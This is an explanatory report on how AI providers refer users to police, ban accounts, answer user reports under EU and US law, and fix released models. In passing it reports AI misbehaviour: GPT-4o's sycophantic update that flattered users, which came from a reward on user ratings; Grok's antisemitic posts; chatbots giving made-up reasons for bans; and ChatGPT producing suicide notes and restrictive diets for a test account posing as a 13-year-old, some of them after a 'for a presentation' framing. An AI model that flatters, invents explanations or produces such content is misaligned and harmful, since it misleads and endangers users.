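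OpenAI has tried to end the federal cases on two grounds. In September it argued that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. A psychotherapist may have such a duty when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, but OpenAI denies that a chatbot company does. The unredacted motion making this argument became public on 7 December, weeks after OpenAI filed it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company has also denied a duty to warn in a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

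In the same motion, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It counts more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 suggestions that Van Rootselaar seek professional help. These figures don't measure how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered. The refusals also suggest a missed opportunity, since a user whose requests are refused 1,800 times is a strong candidate for human review.

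OpenAI adds that in autumn 2025, after a run of cautious replies, she complained about a newer version of ChatGPT and said she would switch to another AI tool. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI had closed her first account in June, so this exchange presumably took place on her second. If so, OpenAI had already banned her and did not know she was back when the model gave her those cautious replies.

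On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chats quoted in the lawsuits secret, apart from narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had cited the police investigation, Canadian privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. She also found that OpenAI had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT.

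No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable. As 정 points out, it has not been proven how specific the conversations were, who decided against a referral or whether a report would have prevented the attack. He adds that OpenAI could have followed its own criteria correctly and still have been negligent, if a court finds that they set too high a threshold for referral.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

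OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. Rijo notes that the company did not disclose which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It linked to two news reports as support, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. According to Rijo, who relays a Kyrgyz news site's report citing the BBC, the farmer is accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.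 His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

Counting back 54 days puts the start of his detention around 20 June. OpenAI must therefore have made the referral before the third quarter began, so it cannot be one of the 200.

Even full statistics on arrests would not show how many referrals were justified. If police visit a man and no attack follows, he may have given up a planned attack because of the visit, or he might never have acted anyway, so an early referral that works can be hard to tell apart from a needless one.

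Referrals are also separate from government requests for data, which police or other agencies initiate. OpenAI received 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months, according to its *Trust & transparency* and an earlier report. It makes more than 200 referrals a quarter, so it now probably volunteers information about users more often than governments ask for the content of their accounts. A company can refuse a government's request, though OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 earlier requests, whereas the company's own review is the only check on a referral before the information reaches the police.

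US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes reports on to the police. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, which is about 300 times its daily average for referrals to police. The legal duty to report helps to explain the gap. So does the evidence, because a match with a known illegal file is strong evidence that a crime has already happened, whereas reviewers of a violent conversation have to guess what might happen.

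Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the same six months (Anthropic, 2026). Of these, 12,614 came from hash-matching, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for previously unknown material, and 193 concerned other offences such as grooming. Anthropic does not explain the remaining 254. Most of the reports therefore concern files that matched known material, not text that Claude wrote. For the previous half-year, Anthropic counted pieces of content (5,005) rather than reports, so the totals are not directly comparable.

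### How certain a provider should be

The Tumbler Ridge case is the obvious argument for a lower threshold for police referrals. OpenAI had enough evidence to ban Van Rootselaar, but it did not refer her to police, so nobody outside the company knew of the danger. The ban also gave her a reason to open a new account, which made her harder to monitor. Police can check firearms records, speak to a family or visit a school, which a reviewer reading a chat cannot do. A referral can also lead to a much milder response than arrest, such as a conversation at the door.

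One argument for a high threshold for police referrals is that it protects people who would never have hurt anyone. Users tell chatbots about violent thoughts because the thoughts frighten them or because they are writing fiction, and some may stop asking for help if they expect a report to the police. In a statement that Edelson PC quotes, OpenAI warned that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. The company had an interest in defending its decision, but the risk is real. Because planned attacks are so rare, a lower threshold would probably add many more harmless people than dangerous ones to the referrals, even with careful reviewers.

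A referral to police can have severe consequences. In the Brazilian case, the farmer spent 54 days in detention without a verdict. A court may yet find that he was planning a murder, and few people would want a company to ignore a threat against an eight-year-old. But his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could show whether the chatbot had introduced the violent ideas or whether the messages were part of a story. Providers could reduce this problem by sending both sides of the relevant exchanges, although that would disclose more of a private conversation.

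A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Let W be the number of needless referrals that someone would accept to prevent one attack, and let s be the chance that a referral stops an attack that would otherwise happen. Referring a user is then worthwhile if

chance that the user will attack > 1 ÷ (1 + s × W)

Suppose that an attack is 100 times as harmful as a needless referral, so that W is 100. If the police always stop an attacker who is referred to them, a provider should refer anyone with more than about a 1% chance of attacking. The threshold rises to 2% if the police succeed half the time, and to 9% if they succeed one time in ten. If needless referrals often lead to weeks in detention, W might be only 10, and the threshold would be 17% with police who succeed half the time. A provider might therefore need different thresholds for different countries, depending on how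 the police there respond.

Reviewers can't measure a 2% risk from a chat, so they use criteria such as "imminent and credible" instead, which leave a lot of room for judgment. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, objects that the companies exercising this judgment also profit from the product. He told Bond that the law should require them to report violent threats, with an independent authority to enforce it.

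A legal duty could have the side effect of exposing companies that actively search for dangerous conversations to more liability than those that don't. 정 observes that courts may regard a company as responsible for managing the danger once it starts searching. Reporting also carries legal risk. He writes that no South Korean statute requires private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crime, while a company that volunteers a user's chats may have to prove that someone's life or safety was urgently at stake. Lawmakers could reduce both risks by defining when providers must report and by protecting those that report in good faith.

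### How many bans are mistakes?

A mistaken ban does less damage than a mistaken referral, but bans are far more common. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table combines these figures with those Anthropic (2026) published for the second half of 2025.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
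| Banned accounts | 1,450,000 | 11,400,000 |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Overturned bans | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeal rate (appeals ÷ bans) | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturn rate (overturned bans ÷ appeals) | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, while the share of banned users who appealed barely changed. About 96% of banned users never appealed, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of them had done anything wrong, so it doesn't follow that one ban in ten is now a mistake or that Anthropic has become three times as careless.

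To see how much this matters, treat every successful appeal as a wrongful ban and every failed one as a correct ban. Then

share of bans that are wrongful = appeal rate × overturn rate + (1 − appeal rate) × q

where q is the share of people who didn't appeal whose bans were wrongful. The answer depends almost entirely on q.

| Assumption about people who did not appeal | Wrongful bans, July–December 2025 | Wrongful bans, January–June 2026 |
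|---|---|---|
| None of their bans were wrongful | 0.12% | 0.37% |
| Wrongful bans were a tenth as common as among those who appealed | 0.43% | 1.4% |
| Wrongful bans were just as common as among those who appealed | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| All of their bans were wrongful | 96.5% | 96.9% |

For the first half of 2026, these percentages correspond to 42,000, about 158,000, about 1.2 million and about 11 million people's accounts. The last assumption is absurd, but the published figures alone can't rule it out.

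The true rate is probably well below 10.6%, because a customer who has lost years of work has more reason to appeal than a spammer who has lost a thousand accounts. But some innocent people won't appeal because they don't notice the ban, don't think an appeal is worth the effort or move to another chatbot. The figures also don't establish whether mistakes became more common. If q was 3.3% in 2025 and 1% in 2026, the share of bans that were wrongful fell from 3.3% to 1.3%, even though the overturn rate tripled.

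Appeal outcomes are also an imperfect measure of which bans were wrong. Anthropic may sometimes restore an account to give the user a second chance, and it may reject appeals from people who did nothing wrong. If one in 20 of the 356,000 unsuccessful appeals in 2026 deserved to succeed, that would add almost 18,000 wrongful bans. Some decisions may also concern appeals or bans from the previous half-year.

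Many of these bans may have nothing to do with what Claude wrote. Anthropic's total includes bans for breaching its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. It does not publish a breakdown, so the eightfold rise in bans does not show that harmful use rose eightfold. OpenAI also closes accounts for reasons such as improper sharing. In November 2026, users complained of a wave of OpenAI bans. Many of the reported cases involved shared accounts or resold credits, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), though OpenAI had not explained the bans.

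A provider could estimate its error rate by having new reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed. If they checked 1,000 and found 20 mistakes, the estimate would be 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. If the provider sampled bans for harmful use separately from bans for location or account sharing, it would also learn how often people lose their accounts over conversations that broke no rule.

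## User reports and the legal duty to answer them

A user report is a complaint about an output that a person sends to the provider or platform. It can reveal problems that no classifier covers. The person may expect an answer, and European Union law sometimes entitles them to one.

### From the button to the reply

Suppose someone sends the schoolteacher the shared ChatGPT link with the invented story of her theft. She can report the page itself or fill in a web form, where she has to pick a reason for her complaint. OpenAI also has a form for content that users believe is illegal, according to its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

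OpenAI first checks the reported page against its own terms. If the page breaks none of them and the teacher has alleged that it is illegal, OpenAI then assesses it under the applicable law, according to its transparency report for 2024. Reviewers act on any violation they find, whatever reason she picked, and close the report if they find none, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The published figures, however, count each report under the reason the user chose, not under what OpenAI found.

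If OpenAI upholds the complaint, it can disable the link, stop the man from sharing the conversation or close his account. For other complaints, it can block a result in ChatGPT's web search or restrict a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has customized. None of these actions corrects the model. A thumbs-down rating may help correct it, because providers can use ratings as a training signal, but submitting one doesn't request the removal of any content.

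Some people may find the reply hard to use. OpenAI asks people to write in English. If they can't, it translates their message with its own tools and answers in English. Its official point of contact for EU users is an AI chat window on its help site, but they can also phone.

A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models may be the only one to receive a user's complaint. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises these developers to give users a visible way to flag content and to send each flag to a monitored queue with enough information to make a decision. It also suggests that they attach a stable code for each user to their requests, so that OpenAI's warnings about misuse can be traced to one person. The guidance covers preventing child sexual abuse, and OpenAI describes it as a starting point rather than a universal standard.

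### Why most harm goes unreported

A user who asks for a scam message or help with an attack has no reason to report the answer. User reports are therefore least useful when the user is the source of the danger, unless the output reaches someone else who can report it.

Other users don't recognise the harm, as in some of the conversations Sheahan studied. Someone who believes a chatbot's wrong medical advice, for example, won't think to complain.

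Some people notice a problem but don't know where to report it, or expect nothing to come of it. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the published policies of 14 American AI tools for generating text and images, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only five explained how to report bad output in general, though six had a channel for copyright complaints. They also read Reddit discussions about moderation. One user of the image generator Midjourney, who had seen many harmless requests blocked, knew how to contact support but wrote that it "takes time and effort every time". Reporting a private chat may also feel risky, since a reviewer might read the user's messages as well as the model's replies.

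These reasons distort the count. Suppose a chatbot gives 3,000 harmful answers, 1,000 of each of three kinds, and one in ten users who recognise and object to a harm report it.

| | Scam message the user asked for | Wrong medical advice | Insult to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users who would object to the harm | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Of those, users who recognise it | 100% | 5% | 95% |
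| Of those, users who report it | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Reports | 1 | 5 | 95 |

The provider receives 101 reports, a recall of about 3.4%. Insults account for 94% of the reports but only a third of the harmful answers, and probably the least serious third. Multiplying the number of reports by 30 would give about the right total of harmful answers but badly wrong estimates for each kind, because users file one report for about every 11 insults but only one for about every 1,000 scam messages.

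Changes in the number of reports over time are just as hard to interpret. If the provider made its report button more prominent and twice as many people used it, reports would rise to 202 with no change in harm. If half as many people reported because they no longer expected a reply, the service would appear safer.

A prominent report button doesn't guarantee any reports. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, put a "Report Content" button on every answer in an experiment with 283 people. Each participant worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns and saw two answers per turn, but nobody reported any of the answers, which numbered at least 2,830.

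This is only weak evidence of under-reporting, because there may have been nothing to report. The participants chose from a list of harmless topics, such as a blog post about learning a language, and OpenAI's moderation classifier had already screened the answers. The researchers were comparing ways of training assistants and added the button as a precaution. The sample is also too small to rule out a reporting rate of 1%, which would be a million people among 100 million users. If that were the true rate in these conditions, a group of 283 would still produce no reports about 6% of the time.

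### Twenty reports and one reply

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested how OpenAI responds when someone reports harmful answers. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how its researchers opened a ChatGPT account as "Mimi", a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, using software that made the connection appear to come from Ireland. On 16 September 2025 they held two conversations with GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. ChatGPT's answers included fictional suicide notes and plans for dangerously restrictive diets.

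The next day the researchers picked the 20 answers they considered most harmful and reported each one through OpenAI's web form. They chose "Violence and self-harm" as the reason, along with the matching subcategory. They then watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks and received one reply, after seven days. It did not identify which of the 20 reports it concerned, address the harmful content or explain what Mimi could do next.

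The result is poor for a company that had directed EU users to this form, especially as the reports concerned a child's account and the most serious kinds of self-harm. But we can't infer from it how often OpenAI answers reports in general. The 20 reports came from one account, on one day, through one form, and concerned two conversations, so OpenAI may have treated them as a single case and meant its one reply to cover them all. Even if the reports had been independent, one reply would be consistent with a true reply rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 25%.

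CCDH's test measured whether OpenAI replied to the 20 reports, so it can't show whether OpenAI reviewed them. OpenAI could have read all 20 and passed them to the staff who train the model without telling Mimi, or it could have ignored 19 of them.

The researchers also got some of the answers by adding "This is for a presentation" when ChatGPT did not readily answer, so the test is a poor guide to how often teenagers see such material by accident. This matters less for the question of replies to user reports, because a reviewer would still have had to decide whether ChatGPT should give those answers to a 13-year-old.

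Gao and colleagues sampled 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about creative work with six AI tools. The discussions offer some evidence from real users, although mostly about people who wanted a block or ban lifted. For three of the tools, users complained that appeals were slow, went unanswered or produced no useful explanation. One person said it took five months to recover an OpenAI account. For five, users complained that they could not tell which rule they had broken, and some asked the chatbot, which gave a made-up reason.

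These accounts show which recourse users lacked, but not how common such failures are, because people with a grievance are more likely to post on Reddit. Only five of the 14 tools clearly described an appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals were for restricted accounts, so users whose requests were blocked usually had no way to appeal. The researchers collected the policies in late 2024, and some companies have since added more detail.

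### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people who report illegal content a right to an answer. Its duties are cumulative, and which ones apply depends on the type of service.

| Duty | Services that have it | What it gives people |
|---|---|---|
| Notice form (Article 16) | Hosting services, which store users' content | An electronic way to report illegal content, a confirmation and a decision |
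| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services | An explanation for the user whose content or account the service has restricted |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public | A free way to challenge the decision for at least six months |
| Trusted flaggers (Article 22) | Online platforms | Faster handling of notices from approved expert organisations |
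| Risk assessment and audit (Articles 34 to 37) | Very large platforms and search engines | Checks on the service as a whole, not an answer to an individual |

A notice has to explain why the content is illegal and where to find it. The service must then decide carefully and without arbitrariness, tell the reporter the outcome "without undue delay" and explain how to contest it. The Act sets no deadline in hours or days. The service does not have to remove everything people report, but a host that learns of clearly illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability.

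On an online platform, both the teacher and the man who posted the accusation could file an internal complaint against the decision, and the platform could not rely on software alone to decide it. They could also take the dispute to an approved body outside the courts. Small companies are exempt from most of the duties that apply only to platforms, so a town forum might have to make a decision on the teacher's notice but not have to provide an internal complaint system.

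Trusted flaggers get very different results from Mimi's. According to Better Internet for Kids, an EU online-safety site, the French trusted flagger Point de Contact sent 29,640 notices to online platforms in 2025, and the platforms removed 28,800 of the items (97%). For child protection, the figure was 99.88%. Priority handling may help, but so does expertise, because Point de Contact's staff know the law and can select clear cases, whereas an ordinary user may report something that is upsetting but legal. The figures cover content on platforms, not answers in a private chat.

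Large companies have struggled to meet these duties. The accounting firm KPMG compared the audits that the Act requires of very large services and found that in 2024/25 auditors gave more negative opinions on the content moderation duties than on any others. The results were especially poor for internal complaints, trusted flaggers and the rules against misuse, which cover people who repeatedly send baseless notices. The notice system had also been a problem the year before.

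A more basic limit of the law is that Article 16 covers only illegal content, and a diet plan or a fictional suicide note can be dangerous for a child without being illegal. OpenAI's failure to answer Mimi's reports may therefore have been bad practice without breaching the duty to reply.

### Which parts of a chatbot the law covers

A hosting service stores information that a user provides and asks it to store. This description fits a forum post, but it doesn't easily fit a chatbot's answer, which the model generates and usually only one person sees.

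Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT fits the EU's Digital Services Act as a hybrid of host and search engine. Like a host, it stores users' prompts and the custom GPTs they build and share. It also searches the web, and the Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. Lorente and Gardhouse add that search engines are a kind of host, because they store people's queries to improve results. Legal scholars disagree about whether search engines are hosts. If they are, people who report an illegal search result are entitled to a decision under Article 16.

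Lorente and Gardhouse's case is weakest for chat without search. They argue that a model trained on much of the internet serves the same purpose as a search engine, since people use both to find information. But the Act counts a search engine's users by their exposure to information that it has "indexed", and a model answering from its training has no conventional index of websites. Storing a user's prompt also doesn't obviously make the model's answer something the user provided. They cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT used search for 46% of queries, so this weakness would affect more than half of them.

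On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot in that group (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function averaged 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025 and, by OpenAI's count, 185.6 million in the same period of 2026. Anthropic said its EU user numbers were "well below" the threshold for the six months to October 2025.

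The extra duties start to apply in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks including illegal content, harm to minors and harm to users' mental well-being. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) notes that the company could be fined if it fails to comply. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

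The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but did not settle how the law treats ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think chat may count as a "related system" of the search engine, which would bring it into the risk assessment. They compare ChatGPT's designation with Snapchat's, which covered its social network but not its private messages.

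The same two paragraphs appear in three places, and the teacher's options differ for each. She has a strong claim to a decision on the shared link, because the man asked OpenAI to store that page and show it to others. She can also send a notice to the forum where he pasted the text. The notice rules probably do not cover the original answer in his private chat.

The Commission was still considering the designation when CCDH published its findings on 30 October 2025, according to *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025). Designation would not give a user like Mimi a right to a reply about a harmful but legal answer. It could still make her reports matter more, because a company that must assess risks to minors will find it harder to justify ignoring their complaints.

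### How to read the published numbers

The European Commission says hosting services must publish how many notices they receive from users and trusted flaggers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish these counts in data files that follow a standard EU template. On their main transparency pages, OpenAI gives more prominence to government requests and child-safety reports, and Anthropic to bans, appeals and child-safety reports.

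The two companies' 2025 files cover different periods and services. OpenAI's runs from January to December and includes ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. Anthropic's runs from May to December and includes only the features of Claude.ai that the company considers covered by the Act. The numbers of notices could therefore differ because of the length of the period, the number of users, the features included or the ease of reporting, as well as the amount of harmful output.

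The median time to act also needs care. For a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI takes the median for each subcategory and then publishes the median of those medians, without giving more weight to the subcategories with more reports. In this invented example, the published figure for the whole category would be two hours:

| Subcategory | Notices | Median time to act |
|---|---|---|
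| A | 1,000 | 200 hours |
| B | 10 | 2 hours |
| C | 5 | 1 hour |

Nearly everyone who complained was in subcategory A, where half the cases took 200 hours or more. A published time of "0 hours" means up to 30 minutes. Neither figure shows whether the reporter heard back, which is what CCDH tested.

Counts of OpenAI's own moderation actions can also mislead. If OpenAI removes a post and closes the account behind it, it counts two actions. It also files warnings under "suspension", so a reader could mistake a warning for a lost account. The count of government orders is easier to interpret. In 2025, OpenAI received no orders from EU governments under the Act, either to remove illegal content or to provide information.

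More data should follow. Very large services have to publish these reports twice a year instead of once, according to CADE's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data*. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that approved researchers will also be able to request internal data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. These researchers might compare user reports with a random sample of conversations to estimate how much harm goes unreported, although privacy rules would limit what they could read.

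### A 48-hour deadline for intimate images

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires websites and apps that mainly host users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, if that person did not consent to its publication. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Act covers realistic AI-made images as well as real ones. The removal duty took effect in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. NCMEC runs a separate service, also called Take It Down, for sexual images of people under 18.

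The Act would not help the teacher, because the man published text. Its removal duty also does not cover an image that a chatbot made in a private conversation and nobody has posted. Once a user posts the image on a forum, the duty applies to the forum, whichever model made the image.

A 48-hour limit is easier to enforce than "without undue delay", since a regulator can compare the times of the request and the removal. It also suits images better than accusations. A moderator can often recognise an intimate image at a glance, but would have to find out whether a teacher stole money before judging a story that says she did. Given only 48 hours, many platforms would probably delete any accusation that drew a complaint, including true ones. Even for images, a short deadline gives platforms a reason to remove them before checking the complaint.

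App stores have their own reporting rules. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app, and tells developers to use those reports to improve their filtering. Apple requires apps with user-generated content to offer a way to report offensive material and to respond promptly. Google's rule covers a chatbot's private answers, the part of the service where it is least clear whether the DSA applies, and it includes offensive material that is legal. But it doesn't apply when someone uses the chatbot in a web browser, and it doesn't require developers to reply to users who report something.

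## Correcting a released model after complaints

Deleting a page or answering a complaint does not change the model. To correct the model, a provider's staff have to recognise that many complaints describe the same fault, reproduce it and choose a remedy. They can add an instruction or a filter, return to the previous version, or retrain the model.

### Finding the fault behind the complaints

Staff can learn little from a single complaint, because a model's answers vary and some are bad by chance. They therefore look for something that several complaints have in common, such as a date, an app or a setting.

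In November 2025 users complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked its verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Some months later, after GPT-5.4 had used the word even more, they looked at which personality users had selected and found the first clue to the cause. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses.

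A general decline in a model's quality is hard to identify from complaints. Users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August because the complaints had looked like normal variation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run Claude. One sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, rising to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got repeated poor answers while others saw nothing wrong.

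A fault this rare is hard to reproduce. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, an engineer who started 100 separate conversations would have had a 45% chance of missing the fault, even if every misrouted request had produced a visibly bad answer. Anthropic's tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. A user who reports an answer may therefore give engineers an example they could not otherwise examine.

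Much the same thing happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Three changes caused faults for different users at different times, and neither staff use nor internal tests initially reproduced them. Two unrelated experiments helped hide one of the bugs from Anthropic's engineers. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use exactly the version that customers use.

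### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Speed in one case | Reach | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | Within a day of OpenAI recognising GPT-4o's fault | Conversations in the app that uses the instruction | Other answers can get worse |
| New filter | The same day for Grok, according to xAI | Only outputs that the filter detects | The filter may block harmless answers |
| Previous version | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | Everyone using the faulty version | Users lose the update's improvements too |
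| Retraining | Months for the goblins | Every app that adopts the new model | Training can introduce new faults |

Correcting a model with an instruction is quick because staff only have to edit the system prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. However, an instruction can have unintended effects. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic tried to make Claude Code less wordy by instructing it to limit final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. While investigating complaints, staff ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

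Instructions also leave the model's underlying habit in place. OpenAI told Codex, its programming tool, to avoid mentioning goblins, then published a command that lets users delete that instruction and bring the goblins back. An instruction in one app also doesn't correct the model elsewhere, so Anthropic's word limit did not affect businesses that connected their own software directly to Claude.

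Filters work best on faults that software can recognise in a single answer, such as hate speech. Sycophancy is harder to filter because the same encouraging sentence may be reasonable for someone who plans to learn the piano but dangerous for someone who plans to stop taking their medication. Even for clearer kinds of harm, the answer filter in the Microsoft and Goodfire study blocked far more harmless answers than harmful ones.

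Engineers can return to a previous version of a model if they know when a fault began, even if they don't know what caused it. Anthropic could not reproduce one of its 2025 bugs on Sonnet 4, but reversed the relevant change there as a precaution. Removing an old fix can be riskier. Earlier, in August 2025, the company had removed a workaround because it believed it had solved the original problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug that sometimes made Claude discard the most probable next word.

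*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users of AI companions grieved over a personality update. A provider that corrects an overly affectionate model may therefore upset the people who were most attached to it.

Retraining can address the cause of a complaint if staff know what it is. In training, a model learns to produce answers that score well on several reward signals. OpenAI found that the signal for the Nerdy personality favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. OpenAI had applied this signal only to Nerdy answers, but the words spread to other answers too, probably in part because it reused some of the model's answers as training examples.

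OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, so GPT-5.5 had the same problem and needed the instruction in Codex.

### How users' approval made GPT-4o worse

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was more serious, because the model also urged users to act on impulse. OpenAI had meant to make the model's personality "more intuitive and effective". In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

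OpenAI published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the training data, and had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

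Suppose a user describes a reckless business plan and the model tries two answers. Each answer's total score is a weighted average of the main reward and the share of users who would give it a thumbs-up.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs-up share | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Total if ratings count for 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Total if ratings count for 40% | 0.66 | 0.68 |

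Once ratings count for more than a third of the total, training favours flattery. The ratings need not be dishonest for this to happen, since people in the example really do like the flattering answer more. But they give their rating when they read it, before they have spent their savings on the plan. (People can also corrupt ratings deliberately, which is a separate problem.)

The trial before release had the same weakness, because it largely measured approval, which the model had been trained to win. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used it. By these measures, the users seemed to like it.

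None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the model despite their impressions because the numbers were favourable, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

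OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff then watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the system prompt late that night and began returning to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the older version first, followed by paying users.

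OpenAI did not say how many complaints it received or how they reached it, so it isn't clear how much they contributed compared with its own monitoring. The complaints did reveal something that the ratings had missed. One likely reason is that each rating covers a single answer, so a user who likes every compliment individually may rate them all well and still complain about how often they appear.

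OpenAI acted quickly compared with the other cases, but the faulty version was still available for several days in a product with 500 million weekly users. Withdrawing it did not correct the advice users had already received, and neither of OpenAI's accounts of the incident mentions any attempt to contact them.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help catch advice that users come to regret but would still miss bad advice that they remain pleased with.

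### Grok's public posts

xAI's Grok replies publicly when people tag it on Musk's social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Anyone on X could see the posts, so xAI did not have to wait for complaints from the people who had asked the questions.

xAI later blamed a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had brought old instructions back into use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation at length. Staff experimented with removing parts of the instructions and identified three passages as the main culprits. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. As a result, xAI said, Grok gave priority to matching earlier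 posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over responding responsibly.

A few days earlier, over the 4 July weekend, xAI had also added an instruction to Grok's published system prompt "to not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The explanation that Engadget quotes does not mention this instruction. The two sets of instructions pushed Grok in a similar direction, so both may have contributed.

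On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model, Maginative reported. If he was right, the instructions brought out a tendency the model already had, and removing them would only make it less visible.

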